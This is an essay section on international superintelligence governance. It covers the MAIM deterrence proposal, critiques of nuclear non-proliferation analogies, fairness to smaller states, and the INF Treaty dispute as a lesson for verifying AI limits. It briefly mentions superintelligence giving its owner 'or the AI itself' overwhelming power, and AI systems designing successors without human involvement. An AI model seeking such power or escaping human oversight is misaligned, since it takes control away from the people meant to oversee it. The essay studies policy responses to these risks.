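*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes controls like those of resolution 1540 to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", but relies on deterrence between the great powers. Each power would threaten to disrupt a rival's project that came close to superintelligence, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

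This is the only one of the three proposals with a direct response to a violation by the United States or China, because the other country would sabotage the project without waiting for a council to vote. The difficulty is deciding when sabotage is justified. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that design their successors without human involvement. The paper responds to critics who find this too vague by arguing that a vague deterrent can still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the generals didn't define how destructive an attack would have to be.

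The comparison is limited because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could keep making its training runs slightly larger without ever giving China a clear moment to act.

Delaney also estimates how likely the arrangement is to work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The inputs are personal guesses, but the calculation shows that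 the arrangement depends on all three steps happening in turn.

Deterrence could also lead to war. Barnett and Scher rate this risk as high, compared with low for an agreed halt. They add that deterrence would require security at AI companies to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing models, yet poor enough for foreign governments to watch the work and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence, because threats on both sides would slow both countries down, whereas a race speeds them up. But it warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left.

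Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without their plan. That is partly right, since governments prepare cyberattacks on one another anyway. But they also advise against protecting AI projects too heavily, and lighter protection would make the projects easier to attack for other reasons. Their better argument is that deterrence could lead to a verified agreement, because governments might accept inspections to avoid being bombed by mistake. Delaney likewise thinks that without verification each side would be tempted to cheat first.

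### Whether nuclear policy is the right model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, would reject much of this. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent because smugglers move chips, China can learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. They also argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb.

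Their third objection is that even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more valuable. If so, governments would gain little from breaking an AI limit by a small amount, but their rivals would also find it hard to justify a serious response. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might be different, though they consider it unproven. This is largely where they disagree with MIRI and Hendrycks, who want their rules mainly because they expect superintelligence to give its owner, or the AI itself, overwhelming power.

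A related objection, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), is that nuclear programs have a clear line between civil and military work and AI does not. The article places the line at enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium, since a country can run power reactors without doing either. The dispute over Iran's enrichment suggests that the line is less clear in practice.

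On exports, Belfield replies that AI chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear goods do. That is a good answer for now, though Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that it will weaken as China builds up its own industry. Hendrycks and Khoja say their argument never depended on the nuclear parallel, which they offer as a teaching aid. They find a closer match in preemptive American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program than in the threat of retaliation that restrains nuclear powers.

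*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the general practice. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly, because it gives people words for strategic problems, makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and can show that a policy will not transfer. Her argument is a persuasive defense of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that any particular institution would work for AI.

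Some of the proposals also overrate the nuclear regime they take as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the NPT and the IAEA as an example of rules that are "agreed upon, enforced, and verified". The IAEA does verify, but it leaves enforcement to the Security Council, whose record with Iran and North Korea is poor. Horowitz and Kahn look instead to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that every country uses. Such standards could make ordinary AI products safer, but they would do little about a government determined to ignore them.

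### Rules written by the countries in front

Countries without advanced AI would have reason to suspect that any of these proposals was meant to protect the countries that lead in AI. The United States faced this suspicion in 1946, when it presented the Baruch Plan for an international body to take over all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. They think the NPT became possible only once both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They expect no agreement on AI until the major powers have a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint.

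Scher and colleagues' draft is fairer than the NPT in one important respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limit as everyone else. But companies could keep running the models they had already built, so American and Chinese firms could sell services that no newcomer would be allowed to match. The two governments could also rewrite the treaty for all its members. India, which rejects the NPT for dividing countries into nuclear haves and have-nots, could make a similar complaint about this draft.

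Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join anyway, given American and Chinese influence and the offer of supervised chips. This seems plausible for small countries, since most could get chips only from members, and many states belong to the NPT despite resenting it. Russia is a harder case because, although it has little frontier AI to give up, it has a Security Council veto and nuclear weapons, and the draft gives it no initial seat on the Executive Council.

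Belfield acknowledges that his agreement could be criticized, like the NPT, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. A government could at least join the first group by adopting the required rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives smaller countries less say, because a state that cannot sabotage an American or Chinese project has no part in the deterrence between the two countries. It would still have to accept controls on its access to chips.

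### An alleged breach by a great power

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what can happen when one great power accuses another of breaking an arms agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors visited missile sites for thirteen years, and Scher and colleagues cite their methods as a model for monitoring chip factories. At former missile plants, for example, inspectors could weigh departing trucks and x-ray some of them.

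In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. It said that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles, that the target rockets used in American missile-defense tests were banned missiles, and that armed drones counted as cruise missiles. The United States rejected all three charges.

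The two governments discussed the dispute in the treaty's commission, which could not rule on who was right. In late 2017 the United States publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 and put export restrictions on two Russian companies that it said had worked on it. American officials later said they thought Russia had hidden the breach by firing the missile a long way from a fixed launcher on land, which the treaty allowed in tests of sea-launched missiles, and a shorter way from a mobile launcher. By their account, the tests together let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

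In December 2018 the United States, with NATO's support, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia displayed the disputed missile's launch canister in January and said the missile's range was 480 kilometers. The United States replied that nobody can tell a missile's range from its canister. It suspended the treaty in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

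Security Council sanctions played no part, because Russia could have vetoed them. The Council met that August, at the request of Russia and China, to discuss the American test, but took no action. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles before the United States did, but dropped the promise in August 2025.

### Reciprocity and its limits

When others cannot punish a state, it may still keep an agreement because it wants the other side to keep it too. Under treaty law, if one party to a two-sided treaty seriously breaches it, the other can suspend or end the treaty without a vote. This threat works when a state would lose more from its rival being freed of the treaty's limits than it would gain by cheating.

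Pressure over a treaty breach worked in the 1980s. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. The Soviet government at first said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States made removing the radar a condition of any new treaty on long-range weapons, which the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, badly wanted. In 1989 his government admitted the breach and agreed to tear the radar down.

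By 2014 the United States had much less to bargain with. It had no ground-launched missiles of the banned type ready to deploy, and losing the treaty was not much of a threat to Russia's government, which already doubted its value. Vladimir Putin had been complaining since 2007 that the treaty restricted Russia while its neighbors built such missiles freely.

Reciprocity could be even weaker for AI. If the United States caught China in a forbidden training run, the obvious response would be to resume its own, but a government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone could hardly make that threat convincingly. A government that did not believe this would have less reason to stop training in the first place. Smaller responses seem more credible, such as withholding new chips, refusing to approve Chinese training runs, or conducting one American run of the same size.

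Verification reduces the chance that a government will respond to a breach that never happened or miss a real one. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so when the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, it had to rely on intelligence, much of which it would not publish. Many of its allies took years to endorse the accusation. Scher and colleagues propose placing permanent inspectors in data centers, which would produce evidence that both governments had seen. The inspectors would also need to examine permitted work closely, since a developer might split a forbidden training run into several lawful ones, much as the United States believed Russia had divided its missile tests.

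Resolving disputes quickly would matter more for AI than it did for missiles. The INF Treaty dispute lasted five years, from the public accusation to the end of the treaty. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the computation needed for a given level of AI performance would fall by a factor of about 180 in five years, so a disputed limit on computation would no longer restrain much.

The INF Treaty also did not bind China, a problem that no inspection could have solved. China had built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia, and American officials gave this as a further reason for leaving. An AI agreement between the United States and China alone would have the same weakness, since it would not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues guess that the next developer outside the two countries would catch up within a couple of years.
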